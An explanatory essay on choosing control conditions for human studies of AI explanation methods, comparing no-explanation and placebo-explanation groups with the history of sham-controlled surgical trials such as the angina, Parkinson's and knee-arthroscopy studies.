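# Designing control conditions for human studies of AI explanation methods

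## What a control group does in a study of AI explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use or oversee them. Its main products are explanation methods, which take a model's output and produce an account of why the model gave it. Testing whether such an account helps anyone requires an experiment with people, but few researchers run one. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability (0.7%) included some form of human study.

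A study of AI explanations needs a comparison group. If people who read explanations predict a model's behaviour correctly 68% of the time, that figure means little until we know how well similar people did without explanations and what they saw instead. The comparison group may have seen nothing, a text that looked like an explanation but carried no information, or other useful information, such as the model's confidence in its answer. Researchers disagree about which comparison is right.

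### What explanation methods produce

A feature attribution gives each input feature (such as a word, a pixel, or a column in a table) a number for its share in the model's output. SHAP and LIME are well-known methods of this type. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) applied LIME to a model that predicts from a person's record whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of the record and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Participants saw five features with their weights. An invented list of this kind might include years of education (+0.20), hours worked per week (+0.12), and age (−0.15).

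A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. For a photograph that a model labelled "dog", the warm colours might lie over the ears and muzzle. They might instead lie over the grass behind the dog, which would suggest that the model had learned the wrong thing.

Some AI explanations give the reason in words. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics with a computer assistant that recommended a move and added an explanation the researchers had written, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." A large language model can write its own explanations, either by reasoning step by step before it answers (a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

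### What the studies measure

Outcomes divide into objective ones, which the researcher scores against a known answer, and subjective ones, which the participant reports.

The objective outcome closest to "understanding the model" is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, with a heat map meant to mark the stretch of curve behind each decision. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's class for 20 more curves. The researchers varied how much of the heat map lay over the right stretch. Accuracy was 69.0% with full overlap, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% with overlaps of 85%, 70% and 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Every participant saw heat maps, so the experiment could not show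 whether the worst ones were useless or drew attention away from the right place. A control group without heat maps would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

A forward simulation test is easy to invalidate. Many explanations reveal the model's output (a LIME explanation can include it), so Hase and Bansal tested people on different items from the ones they had seen explained. They also balanced the items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that nobody could score well just by working out the true answer.

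In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. In one of their illustrations, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes the same question about a sports car. When volunteers could see the model's written explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Everyone saw the explanation second, and no group had a second look without one, so even the two-point gain in accuracy may be partly due to practice.

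Some researchers now replace the human predictor with a language model, which is cheaper but risky. In the same experiment, the language-model judge agreed with the human yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak simulator models and misled strong ones, so the result can depend on which simulator the researcher picks.

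Other studies measure what people do with the model's advice, including whether they catch its errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction first and the explanation afterwards. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% on items where the AI was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% on items where it was right. The margin of error was wide, but the results gave no sign that explanations helped participants catch mistakes. Another outcome is the quality of the final decision, sometimes judged by whether the person and AI together beat the AI alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the prediction beat the AI alone. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

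Subjective outcomes come from questionnaires. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, as *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reproduces it, includes the item "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." Trust questions can be as simple as "Do you trust the AI assistance?", a wording collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). These answers are useful because people may refuse to use a system they distrust, but they are a poor substitute for measuring understanding. In the heat-map experiment, 59% of the group with fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of the group with the worst explanations, although that group performed close to chance. Across conditions, Baer and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.24 between any rating and accuracy.

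### Control groups, placebos and blinding

A control group does the same task under the same conditions, but without the thing being tested. Its first use is to show what would have changed anyway. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best ages for hypothetical people to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. Participants did ten practice scenarios, learning the right answer after each, and then ten test scenarios. The group that received no explanations still improved, with its average error falling from 3.23 years in practice to 2.87 in the test. The average error of the group with informative explanations fell from 2.95 to 2.52. Without the no-explanation group, a reader could not tell how much of that fall came from practice.

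The comparison is fair only if the groups were alike at the start. Assigning participants at random makes the groups alike on average. If participants chose their own group, the more curious and diligent ones might pick the explanations and do better because of those traits.

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment without the ingredient or step believed to work, such as a sugar pill or a sham operation. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but lacks the information about the model that is supposed to help. In the chess study, the placebo was a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", which gave learners no new information because they already knew that the computer recommended its best move.

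Studies use placebos because believing that one is being helped can have effects, as can the help itself. An expectation effect is a change in performance or ratings caused by that belief. Demand characteristics are cues that lead participants to guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. In medicine, for example, patients may exaggerate their improvement to please their doctors (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009, *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*). Expectation effects and responses to demand characteristics are hard to separate on a questionnaire, because a participant who rates an explanation as helpful may feel helped or may be polite.

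Blinding keeps participants, researchers or both from knowing who is in which group. Researchers can check it afterwards by asking for guesses, which the Bang blinding index turns into a score. A placebo makes blinding possible. Untreated patients know they are untreated, and *The nocebo effect as a source of bias* describes how the disappointment can make their symptoms worse, which makes the treatment they are compared with look more effective. People who see no explanation will be disappointed only if they expected one, so what the instructions promise matters a good deal.

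### Separating content from presence

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns participants to three groups and measures forward simulation. The figures are invented.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% |
| Placebo explanation | 66% |
| Real explanation | 68% |

The content effect is the part of an explanation's benefit that comes from its information about the model, and the presence effect is the part that comes from having any explanation at all. The presence effect includes the effects of expectation, closer attention, extra effort and more time on the task.

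- Real minus none is 68 − 60 = 8 points, the content effect and the presence effect together.
- Real minus placebo is 68 − 66 = 2 points, the content effect.
- Placebo minus none is 66 − 60 = 6 points, the presence effect.

A study with only the first and last groups would correctly report a gain of 8 points. But it would be wrong to conclude that the method had conveyed 8 points' worth of understanding of the model, because an explanation that conveyed nothing produced a gain of 6 points. *Real minus none* is the quantity that *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the behavioural value of an explanation, meaning the average difference in accuracy with and without it. This may be the number that matters to someone deciding whether to display explanations at all.

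The scheme comes from medicine, where *Contextual effects* (Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues, 2024) sets out the same three subtractions. Krogsbøll and colleagues applied a version of them to 37 trials with 2,900 patients, measuring each group's change from its own starting point. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. So 24% of the treated group's improvement would have happened anyway, another 20% came with the placebo, and a little over half came from the treatment.

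Results from real explanation studies can differ from those in the invented table. In the Social Security experiment, which had 63 people in each group, the average test error was 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with a placebo and 2.52 with an informative explanation. The content effect was a 0.53-year reduction in error, and the presence effect was a 0.18-year increase, too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing only the informative explanation with no explanation would have shown a reduction of 0.35 years that was not statistically significant. Shymanski and colleagues found that satisfaction with the assistant was equal, within half a point on a seven-point scale, for placebo and informative explanations, so the content effect on satisfaction was close to zero. The content and presence effects therefore depend on the outcome measured as much as on the explanation method.

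An explanation's content can help people with the task without telling them anything particular to the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a language-model judge the chain of thought of one model, Llama, and asked it to predict answers. The judge's exact-match score rose by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models' answers. Much of what the chain of thought supplied was evidently knowledge about the question. Subtracting the placebo score from the real-explanation score would count the benefit of that knowledge as an effect of content, unless the placebo supplied the same knowledge.

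### When the two effects do not add

The subtraction assumes additivity, meaning that the content effect is the same size whether or not the presence effect is there. If that assumption is false, real minus placebo gives the content effect plus an interaction, a bonus or penalty that arises only when the two effects occur together. We can't tell from the three accuracies in the invented example whether additivity holds, because all of the following cases produce exactly 60%, 66% and 68%.

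| Case | Presence alone | Content alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | +6 | +2 | 0 |
| The effects overlap | +6 | +6 | −4 |
| Content works only with presence | +6 | 0 | +2 |

In the second case, the information adds 6 points by itself, but many of the mistakes it corrects are ones people also avoid when any explanation makes them slow down, so the placebo comparison understates its effect by two thirds. In the third case, the information helps only people who read it closely, not those who expect no help and skim it. The total effect is 8 points in every case, but the share that can be credited to the content differs.

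Pharmacologists test for this with a balanced placebo design, which crosses what people receive with what they are told. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, injected volunteers' jaw muscles with painful saline, with or without the painkiller lidocaine, and either announced a painkiller or did not. The separate effects of the drug and the announcement added up to 6,279 units of pain relief (intensity summed over time), but the two together produced only 5,455. Subtracting the placebo result would have understated the drug's effect by about 18%. Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016), in *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, found the reverse with hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine. The total effect on drowsiness was 139.7 units, while the separate effects added up to 99.1. Researchers therefore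 can't assume the direction of the error in advance, and it may even vary between outcomes of the same substance. According to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, caffeine's drug and placebo effects add for alertness but not for tension.

The effects of placebo and content could overlap in explanation studies because accuracy has a ceiling. On one type of altered question in the GPT-4 experiment, volunteers predicted 82% of the answers without an explanation and 84% with one. A placebo that raised their accuracy slightly would have left even less room for the content to improve it. A full balanced design is harder to copy from drug trials, because a researcher can give someone a drug without their knowledge, but people have to read an explanation to use it. The nearest equivalent is to present a real explanation as generic filler text, which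 removes the expectation but keeps the reading time and attention.

Saueressig and colleagues advise keeping the additive model unless there is real evidence against it and the error would matter to the analysis. This is a reasonable default for explanation studies if researchers treat "6 of the 8 points" as a reading that depends on an assumption. The subtraction also assumes, separately from additivity, that the presence effect is equally strong in the real and placebo groups. If participants find the placebo text thin and stop reading it, they lose some of the presence effect as well as the content, so real minus placebo overstates the effect of the content.

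## How surgery came to test operations against sham operations

Surgeons had to decide what a control group should receive long before researchers studying AI explanations did. An operation gives a patient several things: a specialist's confidence, an anaesthetic, a wound, weeks of rest or exercise, and the step, such as cutting or grafting, that is supposed to treat the condition. A sham operation includes everything except that step. Surgeons rarely used sham operations for most of the twentieth century. Probst, Grummich and colleagues point out in *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* (2016) that no law requires surgeons to test a new operation the way a company must test a new drug, so most procedures entered practice without reliable evaluation.

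### Tying off arteries for angina

Angina is chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. Two arteries, the internal mammaries, run down the inside of the chest wall, and each sends a small branch towards the heart. Surgeons reasoned that tying off the artery below this branch would send more blood into the branch and on to the heart through small connecting vessels. The operation needed only a small cut between two ribs under local anaesthetic. *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion* (Bigler and Seiler, 2019) traces it to a surgeon named Fieschi in 1939. Twenty years later, Battezzati and colleagues reported consistent improvement in 304 patients, lasting up to four years, and Kitchell and colleagues reported relief in 68% of another 50. Neither study had a control group.

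According to *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016), the operation was by then the most popular treatment for angina. Leonard Cobb and his colleagues doubted the results and in 1959 published a double-blind trial with 17 patients, many of them too ill to work. The doctors told the patients that the operation was unproven but said they were optimistic about it. They did not mention that this was a controlled trial or that some patients would not get the operation. Every patient had the anaesthetic and the skin incision. The surgeons then tied the arteries in eight patients and left the arteries untied in the other nine.

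Over the following three to fifteen months, five of the eight patients with tied arteries reported significant improvement, and so did five of the nine who had the sham. When Cobb's team compared exercise tests from before and after surgery, only two patients had improved, and both were in the sham group. Dimond and colleagues published a second trial in 1960, in which nine of 13 patients improved after the real operation and all five improved after the sham.

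These famous trials were very small. Combined, they showed improvement in 14 of 21 patients (67%) after the real operation and 10 of 14 (71%) after the sham. A rough calculation gives that difference a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way, so the real operation could have been much better or much worse than the sham. Bigler and Seiler, who favour reviving the idea with modern catheters, argue that testing a treatment for a complaint as subjective as angina needed about ten times as many patients. They also think surgeons gave up the operation mainly because bypass surgery arrived.

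They are right that the trials could not show that tying the arteries was useless, but the trials did show that the earlier reports were no evidence that it worked. Kitchell's 68% had looked impressive because readers implicitly compared it with patients who stay ill. After Cobb and Dimond, the natural comparison was with patients who had only a cut in the skin. Similarly, a placebo group in an explanation study may be too small to prove that an explanation method fails, but large enough to show that a high score among people who read the explanations proves little.

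Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist, argued more generally in his 1961 paper "Surgery as Placebo" that placebo effects can be powerful in operations as well as in drug treatment. He had already claimed in 1955, from 15 trials with 1,082 patients, that placebos worked for about 35% of people. *Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect* (Benedetti, 2022) sets out the main criticism of that figure, which is that Beecher did not compare patients on placebo with untreated patients, so he could not separate the placebo's effect from spontaneous recovery. Cobb and Dimond had no untreated patients either, so nobody knows how many of the sham patients who got better would have done so without the sham operation.

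The problem persisted after Beecher. In *The sham effect of invasive interventions in chronic coronary syndromes*, Palma, David and colleagues (2022) pooled the 546 sham patients from 16 angina trials, including Cobb's, and compared their condition before and after the sham procedure. Angina attacks fell by 53%, while time on an exercise test rose by only 7%. Palma and colleagues call this the sham effect, but the change also includes normal fluctuations in the disease, and people tend to enter trials when their symptoms are at their worst. The reviewers also used each trial's most favourable follow-up, which makes the figures larger.

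### Grafts and genes for Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. In the late 1980s, surgeons began to replace these cells with ones from aborted fetuses. Patients seemed to benefit in open trials, where everyone knew who had received the graft. Curt Freed and colleagues then ran a blinded trial with 40 patients. In the sham operation, surgeons drilled holes in the skull but did not pierce the membrane around the brain.

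After a year, the average rating on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better) was 0.0 with the graft and −0.4 with the sham, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients under 60 did improve on standard Parkinson's tests, as Hostiuc and colleagues report, but five patients with grafts later developed involuntary movements or muscle contractions. A second trial, by Olanow and colleagues, used tissue from either one fetus or four. Over two years, the sham patients declined most and the patients with tissue from four fetuses held roughly steady, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

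Three later trials tested other implants, again with partly drilled holes as the sham. The figures are average improvements in points on a standard 108-point scale of movement problems, measured while patients were off their medication.

| What surgeons put into the brain | Follow-up | Real operation | Sham operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene for neurturin, a growth factor | 12 months | 7.2 | 6.9 |
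| Retinal cells that make a dopamine precursor | 12 months | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Gene for an enzyme, glutamic acid decarboxylase | 6 months | 8.1 | 4.7 |

Only the last of the five, by LeWitt and colleagues, found that the operation beat the sham. An uncontrolled study of the same gene would have shown a gain of 8.1 points, but patients who received no gene improved by more than half that amount. An uncontrolled study of the retinal cells would have shown a larger gain, even though the treatment did no better than drilling.

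The sham groups' results also varied widely, although the disease was the same and the shams were similar. The groups improved by between 4.7 and 10.1 points in the three later trials and worsened in the two graft trials. Differences in scales and follow-up times explain some of this variation, but a researcher still could not have measured the sham response once and subtracted it from the next trial's result. Similarly, a researcher who knows how much a placebo explanation helped in a chess study will need a new placebo group for a study of medical images.

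### Knees, and what patients are told

By the end of the twentieth century, American surgeons were performing about 650,000 arthroscopic operations a year for osteoarthritis of the knee, at around $5,000 each. In arthroscopy, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and fine instruments. For osteoarthritis, the surgeon washed out the joint (lavage) and sometimes also trimmed rough tissue (debridement). Bruce Moseley, a surgeon in Houston, and his colleagues found no clear physiological reason why either procedure should relieve pain. In a trial published in 2002, they randomly assigned 180 patients to debridement, lavage or a sham operation with three skin incisions.

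Two years later, the average pain scores, on a scale where 100 is the worst, were 51.4 after debridement, 53.7 after lavage and 51.6 after the sham. The sham was convincing, since 86.2% of the sham group told the researchers they believed their operation was real, compared with 86.8% of patients who had a real one.

Unlike Cobb's patients, Moseley's had agreed to a trial in which they might get a placebo. Of the 324 patients who qualified, 44% declined. Those who enrolled had reason to wonder whether their operation was real, so they expected less from it than Cobb's patients, who had no reason to doubt theirs. This lower expectation affected the real operation as well as the sham, which keeps the comparison fair but makes both groups less like ordinary patients.

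Trials vary widely in what they tell patients about the placebo. Cousins, Blencowe and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting of key methodological issues in placebo-controlled trials of surgery needs improvement*, reviewed 96 trials of invasive procedures and found that only 11 reported this information. In two of those, patients had to write out a statement that they might receive placebo surgery and that it would not help their condition. In another, the researchers told patients that the placebo procedure might improve their symptoms. Sham groups that differ in how much relief they expect are different controls, even if the surgeon does the same thing to both.

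### Spines and shoulders

Two trials in 2009 found that vertebroplasty had no clear advantage over a sham procedure in relieving pain, even though its mechanism seems obvious. In vertebroplasty a doctor injects bone cement into a cracked vertebra to stabilise it. Kallmes and colleagues, in *A Randomized Trial of Vertebroplasty for Osteoporotic Spinal Fractures*, compared it with a sham in 131 patients. For the sham, doctors numbed the same spot, pressed on the patient's back and opened the container of cement solvent so that the room smelled as it would during the real procedure. A month later the groups' pain scores differed by 0.7 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Buchbinder and colleagues, with 78 patients, found a similar difference of 0.6 points after three months. A later sham-controlled trial, VAPOUR, found a benefit in patients with fractures less than six weeks old,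 so the earlier results may not hold for every kind of patient.

These trials could show whether an operation beat its sham, but not whether the sham itself did anything, because none had an untreated group. The CSAW trial of shoulder surgery, which Beard, Rees and colleagues published in 2018 as *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain*, added one. In decompression the surgeon shaves away bone and soft tissue thought to be pinching a tendon. The researchers randomly assigned 313 patients to decompression, to arthroscopy in which the surgeon looked inside the joint but removed nothing, or to no treatment. After six months they compared the groups on a shoulder score from 0 to 48, where higher is better. They had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 4.5 points would be too small for patients to care about.

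| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decompression minus sham | −1.3 | −3.9 to 1.3 |
| Decompression minus no treatment | 2.8 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Sham minus no treatment | 4.2 | 1.8 to 6.6 |

These are the same three subtractions as in the invented explanation study earlier. Without the sham group, the researchers would have reported that decompression works, with a small but statistically significant benefit. If they had left out the untreated group instead, they would have reported that decompression is no better than a sham, and readers could have concluded either that both operations help or that shoulders heal by themselves. With all three groups, the researchers could see that having an operation was slightly better than having none, and that removing the bone added no further benefit.

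The 4.2 points may not be entirely a placebo effect, because the untreated group differed from the sham group in more than belief. Patients in both surgical groups received physiotherapy afterwards, which may have helped. Untreated patients also knew that they had received no treatment. *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* (Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues, 2020) explains that this can distort a trial, because patients who hear about an operation and then don't get it may be less satisfied with the care they do receive and seek surgery. In trials that compared knee surgery with exercise, a quarter or more of the patients assigned to exercise later had the operation.

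### The FIDELITY trial

The meniscus is a pad of cartilage in the knee that often frays with age. In arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, the surgeon trims away the torn part. It is one of the most common orthopaedic operations, and Sihvonen and colleagues count over half a million a year in the United States. Their Finnish trial, FIDELITY, tested it in 146 people aged 35 to 65 at five hospitals. All had been in pain for at least three months and had not improved with conventional treatment. Each had a tear that both a scan and a look inside the joint confirmed. The researchers excluded people with established osteoarthritis, an obvious injury or a recently locked knee.

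Every patient first had a diagnostic arthroscopy. The team then opened an envelope that assigned the patient to real surgery (70 people) or sham surgery (76). In the sham, the surgeon imitated the sounds and sensations of trimming and kept the patient in the operating room for as long as the real operation would have taken. Both groups went home with the same walking aids and exercise programme. Because both groups had the diagnostic arthroscopy, the comparison isolates the effect of the trimming.

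The researchers first reported their results in *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy versus sham surgery for a degenerative meniscal tear* (2013). After a year, scores on a 100-point scale of knee function had risen by 21.7 points with real surgery and 23.3 with the sham. Surgery also showed no advantage on two other main measures, a quality-of-life score and pain after exercise.

The five-year results were much the same. Average pain after exercise had fallen from 5.8 to 2.0 out of 10 in the surgery group, and from 6.1 to 2.2 in the sham group. On the quality-of-life score, which also runs to 100, surgery patients had gained 1.7 points less than sham patients, with a confidence interval from 7.7 points less to 4.3 points more. The researchers had set 15.5 points as the smallest improvement worth having. Even the top of the interval is far below that, so FIDELITY ruled out a worthwhile average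 benefit for patients like these, whereas the mammary artery trials had only failed to find a benefit.

There were also early signs of harm. Osteoarthritis had progressed on X-rays in 72% of the surgery group and 60% of the sham group, although a difference of that size could be chance. Catching or locking of the knee troubled 29% of patients after surgery and 12% after the sham, and surgeons often regard these symptoms as a good reason to operate. To keep their hopes from influencing the analysis, the writing committee read these results with the groups labelled only A and B, and agreed in writing on what they would conclude in either case before the statistician told them which group was which.

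In April 2026 the team published the ten-year results, with 133 of the 146 patients still taking part. The surgery group now did worse than the sham group on all three main measures, by 9.4 points on quality of life, 5.1 on knee function and 0.86 on pain (HealthDay, 2026). Osteoarthritis had progressed in 81% of the surgery group and 70% of the sham group. Knee replacement, or an operation to realign the leg, had followed in 12% of the surgery group and 4% of the sham group. That is about eight people against three, so it is weak evidence by itself. The investigators' summary, reprinted in Medical Brief's *Common knee surgery ineffective, may make things worse*, is "no benefit and possible harm", which seems about right. The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit, but the surgery group did worse on every measure.

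Some surgeons objected that the patients in FIDELITY were not typical. Sihvonen and colleagues agreed, and replied that they had picked the people most likely to benefit, so an operation that failed in them would be unlikely to do better in everyone else. Other surgeons objected that the patients' pain may not have come from the meniscus. That may well be true, but the researchers selected patients by the same examinations and scans that surgeons use to decide whom to operate on. If those methods cannot identify the patients whose pain comes from the tear, surgeons face the same problem in ordinary practice.

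The effect on practice has been uneven. Teppo Järvinen, who co-led the trial, told KFF Health News for *Knee Pain?* that rates of the operation have dropped by 90% in Finland. In the traditional US Medicare programme, the number of operations fell more slowly, from about 169,000 in 2014 to 91,000 in 2024. A committee of European and American orthopaedic societies now recommends trying physical therapy first but still endorses the operation.

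### How often operations beat their shams

Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues found 53 sham-controlled trials in *Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery* (2014). Patients in the sham group improved in 39 of them. The real procedure did better than the sham in 26 trials, usually by a small margin, and no better in the other 27. Probst and colleagues defined surgery more strictly, requiring an incision and excluding procedures done through a natural opening or a needle puncture. Only ten trials with 840 patients qualified, and in eight of them the operation did no better than the sham.

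The figure of eight out of ten is limited evidence about surgery in general, because five of the ten trials tested implants for Parkinson's disease and two were Moseley's knee trial and its pilot. Some of the failures may also be false negatives. In a trial of surgery on the nasal septum for sleep apnoea, four of 27 patients responded to the operation and none of 22 responded to the sham. A modest real benefit could produce that result in a small trial. The two successes were LeWitt's gene therapy and a sling that surgeons fit during prolapse repair to prevent incontinence. A year later, 27.3% of women with the sling were incontinent, against 43.0% of those who had only the skin incisions.

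A bigger problem is that the operations tested are not a representative sample of surgery. Surgeons run sham-controlled trials when someone doubts that an operation works, as Cobb and Moseley did, and when a sham is safe enough to be allowed. They do not run them for operations whose effects are plain to see, such as stopping a haemorrhage. Only 11 of the 96 trials that Cousins and colleagues reviewed tested traditional open surgery, and most of the rest tested procedures done through a scope, a needle or a very small cut. Many of the operations also treat pain, which patients must rate themselves. These reviews therefore do not show that half of all surgery is no better than a sham.

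But some of the operations that failed to beat a sham were among the most common in their fields, and all ten trials in Probst's review followed earlier data that favoured the operation. We can't tell from the reviews how many operations would fail, but they show that encouraging results without a sham control are a poor guide to which ones will. The same caution about failure rates will apply to explanation methods once enough of them have been tested against a placebo. Researchers who add a placebo group probably suspect that their method needs one, so the failure rate in those studies may be higher than for explanation methods in general.

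### What failed to predict success

Most of the operations that failed had a plausible mechanism, and some of the mechanisms were partly right. Bigler and Seiler report that when cardiologists recently blocked the right mammary artery in 50 patients with a small device, an index of blood supply through the heart's side vessels rose from 0.071 to 0.132. So the surgeons of the 1950s may have been right about where the blood would go. But the index usually has to be above 0.20 to 0.25 for the heart to show no sign of oxygen shortage, and the study had no control group. The knee tears that surgeons trimmed were also real, but scans often find the same tears in people over 50 who have no pain. Similarly, an explanation method such as a heat map may mark exactly the pixels that drove the model's output and still not help a person predict what the model will do next.

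Experts' conviction was no better a guide to whether an operation worked. Knee surgeons see most of their patients recover and naturally credit the operation. Robert Brophy, an orthopaedic researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, told KFF Health News that evidence is growing for "judicious use" of meniscus surgery in older patients, but that "many patients do benefit". Many do improve, but a surgeon who never performs sham operations cannot see that patients improve as often after a sham.

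Patients' satisfaction in FIDELITY did not show whether trimming the cartilage had helped, although such evidence is appealing because it comes from the people the operation is meant to benefit. A year after real surgery, 77% of patients were satisfied, 90% thought they had improved and 93% would have been willing to have it again. *Sham surgery shows similar results to arthroscopic partial meniscectomy* (Linnehan, 2016) reports that Järvinen believed these were the best published results for the operation. The sham group's results were almost the same. At five years, 78% of the surgery group and 84% of the sham group were satisfied. Both groups had good reason to be, since their knees hurt less. Satisfaction was an equally poor guide to the value of the explanations in the Social Security experiment.

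## The case for comparing with no explanation

Most researchers who test AI explanations use a control group that sees the model's outputs without an explanation. This control is simpler than a sham like those in the surgical trials.

The best argument for this design is that it matches a decision somebody has to make. A hospital that already shows its staff a model's predictions can add explanations or leave them out. It would never install a placebo explanation, so a comparison with one does not measure the effect of the hospital's choice. If explanations help partly because people slow down when there is something to read, the hospital's staff will slow down too, and their patients will benefit. In the invented example with accuracies of 60%, 66% and 68%, the hospital gains 8 percentage points regardless of how much comes from the explanations' content and how much from their presence.

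A control with no explanation is also easier to reproduce than a placebo explanation. Patients' responses to sham operations varied widely even within one disease, and placebo explanations may vary at least as much, because each research team writes its own. Without a placebo group, researchers can put more participants in the other groups. The Social Security experiment divided 189 people among three groups. Had it used two groups of about 95, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about 18% smaller.

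### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

Medical researchers call a trial pragmatic if it tests whether a treatment helps under the conditions in which people will use it. An explanatory trial tests whether the treatment helps for the stated reason, under conditions that isolate that reason. The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch introduced the distinction in 1967. They imagined a drug that patients must take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make them more sensitive to it. In an explanatory trial, the control patients also wait 30 days, so the groups differ only in the drug. In a pragmatic trial, the control patients start radiotherapy at once, because that is what doctors would do without the drug. If the delay did more harm than the drug did good, patients who took the drug could do better than the controls in the explanatory trial but worse in the pragmatic one.

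Explanations also take time to read. In a pragmatic study, the control group can spend that time on the task. In an explanatory study, the researcher might give the control group something else to read for just as long. Neither control is better in general. Wartolowska, Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues (2022) write in *The importance of using placebo controls in nonpharmacological randomised trials* that the choice depends on the aim of the trial, and that an untreated group is suitable for finding out whether a treatment is better than doing nothing.

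### The "Fool's gold" dispute

Rohan Anand and colleagues defended open trials in a 2020 article in the BMJ, "Fool's gold? Why blinded trials are not always best". They argued that blinding adds cost and complexity and can make a trial less like ordinary care, where patients and doctors know which treatment they are using. If that knowledge changes how people behave, a pragmatic trial should include the change.

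Wartolowska and colleagues make the opposing case. Many trials now rely on patients' own ratings, which are especially prone to bias when patients know what they received. Even death counts can be biased in an open trial, because patients may seek, and doctors may provide, other treatment. They also argue that benefits from the setting of a treatment do not justify a costly and risky procedure.

These objections are weaker for explanation studies. Participants cannot improve a forward simulation score by being polite. In an online experiment, they usually see only their own version of the task, so those without explanations may not know that anyone else has them. Showing someone a paragraph of text also carries much less risk than surgery. But participants can still try harder because they feel helped, and an explanation does harm if it persuades people to accept a wrong answer. A no-explanation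 control can reveal that harm if the researcher looks for it.

### Showing people how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) looked for such harm in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Apart from a group with no model, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model appeared to use two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see the weight it gave to each. Participants who could not see the weights were the no-explanation control.

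Before each prediction appeared, participants guessed what it would be. Their average errors were as follows.

| Model | Weights hidden | Weights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $206,000 | $132,000 |
| Eight features | $239,000 | $261,000 |

Seeing the weights made the two-feature model much easier to simulate, but the group that saw all eight weights of the larger model simulated worst. Better simulation did not lead to better estimates of the true price. With the two-feature model, participants' own estimates were off by an average of $233,000 when they saw the weights and $232,000 when they did not. People with no model at all were off by $331,000. If the researchers had used only the no-model group as a control, they would have attributed a $98,000 improvement to the explanation when it came from the prediction. A no-explanation group therefore has to see the model's output.

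The researchers also included an apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who did not. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, but disappeared in a third, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the unusual bathroom count, so in the last experiment they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, the average estimate was $1.43 million with the weights shown and $1.32 million with them hidden. With the warning, it was $1.27 million in both groups.

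A designer can act on this result without a placebo group, by adding the warning or asking people for their own estimate first. The reason for the harm is less certain. A panel of irrelevant numbers would have tested the distraction theory directly, because it would have cluttered the screen without giving people any information about the model.

### Highlighting words in fake reviews

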